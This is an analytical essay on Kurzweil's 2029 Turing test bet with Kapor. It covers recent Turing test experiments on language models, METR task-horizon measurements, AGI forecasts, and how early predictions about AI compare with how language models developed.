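The rules don't state how many of the three trials the computer has to pass. The committee still has to settle this, and its choice could decide the bet. Suppose a computer is so convincing that the judges can only rank the candidates at random. Counting all the possible rankings, it has a 9/16 chance, or about 56%, of passing the ranking test in each trial, because some foils will beat it by luck. If it always passes the other test and the trials are independent, its chance of success is 1 − (7/16)³, or about 92%, when one successful trial is enough, and (9/16)³, or about 18%, when it must pass all three.

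### Why Kapor expected to win

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that people's bodies, senses and emotions shape what they think and talk about. Because a computer has none of these, he thought a clever judge could expose it by asking about ordinary human experience. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both rely on remembering facts. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

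Kapor also asked where the machine would get its knowledge. Kurzweil expected it to read scanned books. Kapor thought this would fail because people can't fully put most of what they know into words, especially about physical and emotional life, so it isn't in the books. He added that scientists had once compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected them to abandon the comparison to a computer too.

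In his *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil answered that machines would have bodies as well, real or virtual. But the most convincing machines have been language models, which have no bodies and learned to talk about taste, embarrassment and grief from what people had written about them. People have evidently written down enough of what they know for a machine to imitate them in a short conversation, even if they can't write down all of it. This weakens Kapor's claim that a machine can't pass for human without human experiences, though it doesn't refute his view that a machine has none.

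### Why the 2025 result doesn't settle the bet

Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Meta's Llama 3.1 was picked 56% of the time, about what guessing would produce. But the experiment differed from the bet in nearly every respect.

| | The bet | Jones and Bergen |
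|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes with both together |
| Judges | Three, chosen by a committee | Students and people recruited online |
| Candidates | One computer and three people | One computer and one person |
| To pass | Fool two judges of three, and rank level with or above two of the people | Judges pick the computer as the human about as often as the real person |

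Jones and Bergen mention the bet's version as a different test and accept that a longer test may be harder. They have since run a fifteen-minute test. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that it had 205 new participants and that the judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. Llama 3.1 got 56% again, so tripling the time didn't help judges identify it as a machine. That is encouraging for Kurzweil, though two hours is eight times as long, and a model would have to keep its invented life consistent throughout.

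Most of the judges made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings, which Kapor would have approved of, but this was not enough to expose the machines. The students did slightly better than the people recruited online. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that this was perhaps because they could ask each other about life on campus. Judges in the bet may not know the human foils, but they could have two hours to look for similar common ground.

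The critic Gary Marcus objected in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that the models needed coaching. The researchers had told them to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Marcus pointed out that without this persona, ChatGPT lost to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords. That was true of GPT-4o, which got 21% against ELIZA's 23%, but GPT-4.5 got 36% without the persona, still well below the human level. His objection matters for judging how intelligent the models are, but much less for the bet, whose rules allow fictional histories and don't forbid coaching.

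Neither man accepted an earlier claim of success. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found it lacking and posted a transcript of his own conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a large language model would pass in 2029 but would first have to go beyond what such models could do in 2022.

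Nobody appears to have held a formal session by October 2026, and neither Kurzweil nor Kapor has conceded. Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, stood at 85% in October 2025, with 525 forecasters. On the prediction site Manifold, traders in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance in July 2025. That market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation, which runs Long Bets, announces his victory, which requires a capable machine and also someone to appoint the committee and hold the interviews.

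### Kurzweil's other tests

Kurzweil could win the bet and still be wrong about human-level AI. In 2005, as AI Impacts quotes him, he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". The experiments suggest that passing the test doesn't show such intelligence. Judges tended to trust a candidate who made typing errors or seemed not to know something, so a model does better when its answers show less knowledge. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is. Researchers largely stopped using it as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an article from CHIA, a Cambridge AI centre.

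In recent interviews Kurzweil has described a stricter test. RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) reports that he expects AI by 2029 that can do any job or task a person can, better and faster. A machine could meet this standard and still fail the bet if judges recognised it by its speed and knowledge. "Any task" includes plumbing and nursing, so the prediction as stated would be false if machines still did even one job badly on 31 December 2029. Kurzweil also recalled a Stanford conference, held after he first named the date in 1999, where experts thought human-level AI would take a hundred years. If his memory is accurate, that estimate now looks much too long.

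Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines in 2045, not to die out, although the article appeared under a headline about the exact date of humanity's end. He kept the 2045 date in his 2024 book and repeated it that summer in a *New York Times* interview, which Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI* summarises.

Kurzweil's 2005 definition of the Singularity included a number that people could check. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s. In an interview on episode 851 of TWiT's *Intelligent Machines*, he said Nvidia's latest chip performs half a trillion calculations a second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. Reaching 10²⁶ would take a further 200-billion-fold increase, which is between 37 and 38 doublings. To get there by 2045, computing per dollar would have to double every six months. At the recent rate for graphics chips,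 one doubling every two and a half years, it would take more than ninety years.

The new definition, a millionfold increase in people's intelligence through a link to AI, avoids this problem, but intelligence has no agreed unit. As an intermediate step that people can check sooner, Kurzweil expects molecule-sized robots to enter the brain through its capillaries in the early 2030s and connect the cortex to remote computers. No such robots exist. The most advanced implants of 2025 recorded from about a thousand electrodes, which a surgical machine had to insert through an opening in the skull.

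### How close are current systems?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, names two developments that would force people who expect human-level AI late to revise their assumptions: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. The report is a small piece of evidence, because language models wrote most of the first draft while people directed, checked and revised it.

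METR measures progress towards the first sign by how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the figure was doubling every four to four and a half months. Two working weeks is 80 hours, five times the Mythos figure. If the figure doubles every four months, models would reach 80 hours in about nine months, or around the end of 2026. This is a rough guide at best, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, its tasks are tidier than most real work, and an employee would need to succeed more than half the time.

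On the second sign, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. In an outside check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

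A gap can close quickly, as it has in mathematics. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The best systems already surpass nearly everyone at some intellectual work, but they still can't be trusted to run a research project from start to finish. That falls short of Kurzweil's standard of "any task" and far short of Bostrom's "practically every field".

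### Forecasts for different events

Forecasters who have seen this progress still disagree widely, partly because they are dating different events.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, published June 2026 | AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | If it happens before 2100 | 2050 |
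| The same, superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a short list of tests in language, mathematics and a video game | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI, which must pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | If science continues without major disruption | 2047 |

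The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, their median date for it is 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. They would presumably consider 2029 or 2030 very unlikely. Metaculus forecasters give about an even chance that the first general AI will arrive before the end of Bostrom's period. Bostrom's prediction also requires the machine to become much smarter than people by then.

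Definitions can't explain the whole difference. The Metaculus definition requires a robot that can assemble a model car and the institute's doesn't, yet the Metaculus forecasters expect their event eighteen years sooner than the institute's experts expect theirs. The two groups evidently disagree about how fast AI will improve. Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisation with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect AI before 2050, but it doesn't show how long before. High benchmark scores are also easier to achieve than reliable work in every office occupation.

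### The route nobody fully predicted

Engineers first train a language model to predict human writing, then train it further on tasks where a person or a program can score the result. Kurzweil expected AI to be copied from scanned brains, and Yudkowsky expected people to write a seed AI by hand. Language models were built in neither way, and they didn't evolve through generations of commercial robots either.

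Kurzweil still came closest to predicting the method. In a 1991 interview that TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* revisits, he complained that people equated AI with expert systems, which follow rules written by programmers. He estimated that 80–90% of the brain is devoted to recognising patterns and acquiring skills. The plan that Kapor ridiculed, a machine that learns from scanned books, is also close to how language models learn. But Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain's design first so that the machine could understand what it read, whereas language models acquired whatever understanding they have from the text they were trained on.

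Vinge came closest on the importance of the internet. He wrote that it was developing faster than any other form of intelligence amplification and might bring the Singularity "before anything else". He imagined the network and its users together becoming a superhuman intelligence. Instead, companies trained language models on the text that users put online. Vinge also guessed that the decisive moment might surprise the researchers, and imagined them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". Language models did gain abilities that nobody had programmed into them, such as translation and simple arithmetic, mainly because engineers made them larger.

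His claim that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building AI has proved less accurate. He had suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. For some years such teams were stronger than any program, but the programs improved until a human partner added very little.

Bostrom was right that a general learning method could achieve much with little built-in knowledge. The same basic kind of network now handles text, images and sound. He expected neuroscientists to discover the method in the brain, but engineers found theirs mostly by trying things out on computers. Moravec understood the economics best. He described large computers at the factory training one mind for many customers to use. Yudkowsky's most useful contribution on this subject was his objection that matching the brain's computing power marks no particular threshold.

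### Would a right date vindicate the argument?

If a computer passes the bet's test in December 2029, and AI can by then do almost any intellectual job, Kurzweil would have been right about something that most experts thought was much further away. That wouldn't show that his argument was right, because AI could have reached that point for reasons other than the ones he gave.

One part of his argument doesn't depend on the route to AI. He held that mainly a lack of cheap computing was delaying AI, and that people would find a method once they had enough computing power at a low price. Language models support this, since nobody could have trained them on the computers of 2000. In the TWiT interview he said they appeared when they did because computing power had grown.

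The rest of his argument explains why the date should be 2029 and not 2015 or 2060, and that part has done badly. The $1,000 computer equal to a brain didn't arrive in 2023, and engineers didn't need the map of the brain that he expected by about 2030. If human-level AI still arrives on time, it will be partly because companies spent far more on computers than he allowed for, which made up for prices falling more slowly than he expected. Those two errors may not cancel out again, so getting 2029 right in this way would be a poor reason to trust his prediction for 2045.

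The same events would fit Vinge's argument better, because his claims were less specific. He listed four routes, didn't say which software would work, and gave a window of twenty-five years. A learned model that surpassed people in 2029 would fit his first route without any adjustment. But it would be weaker evidence about his judgement, since almost any other way of building such a machine would have fitted too.
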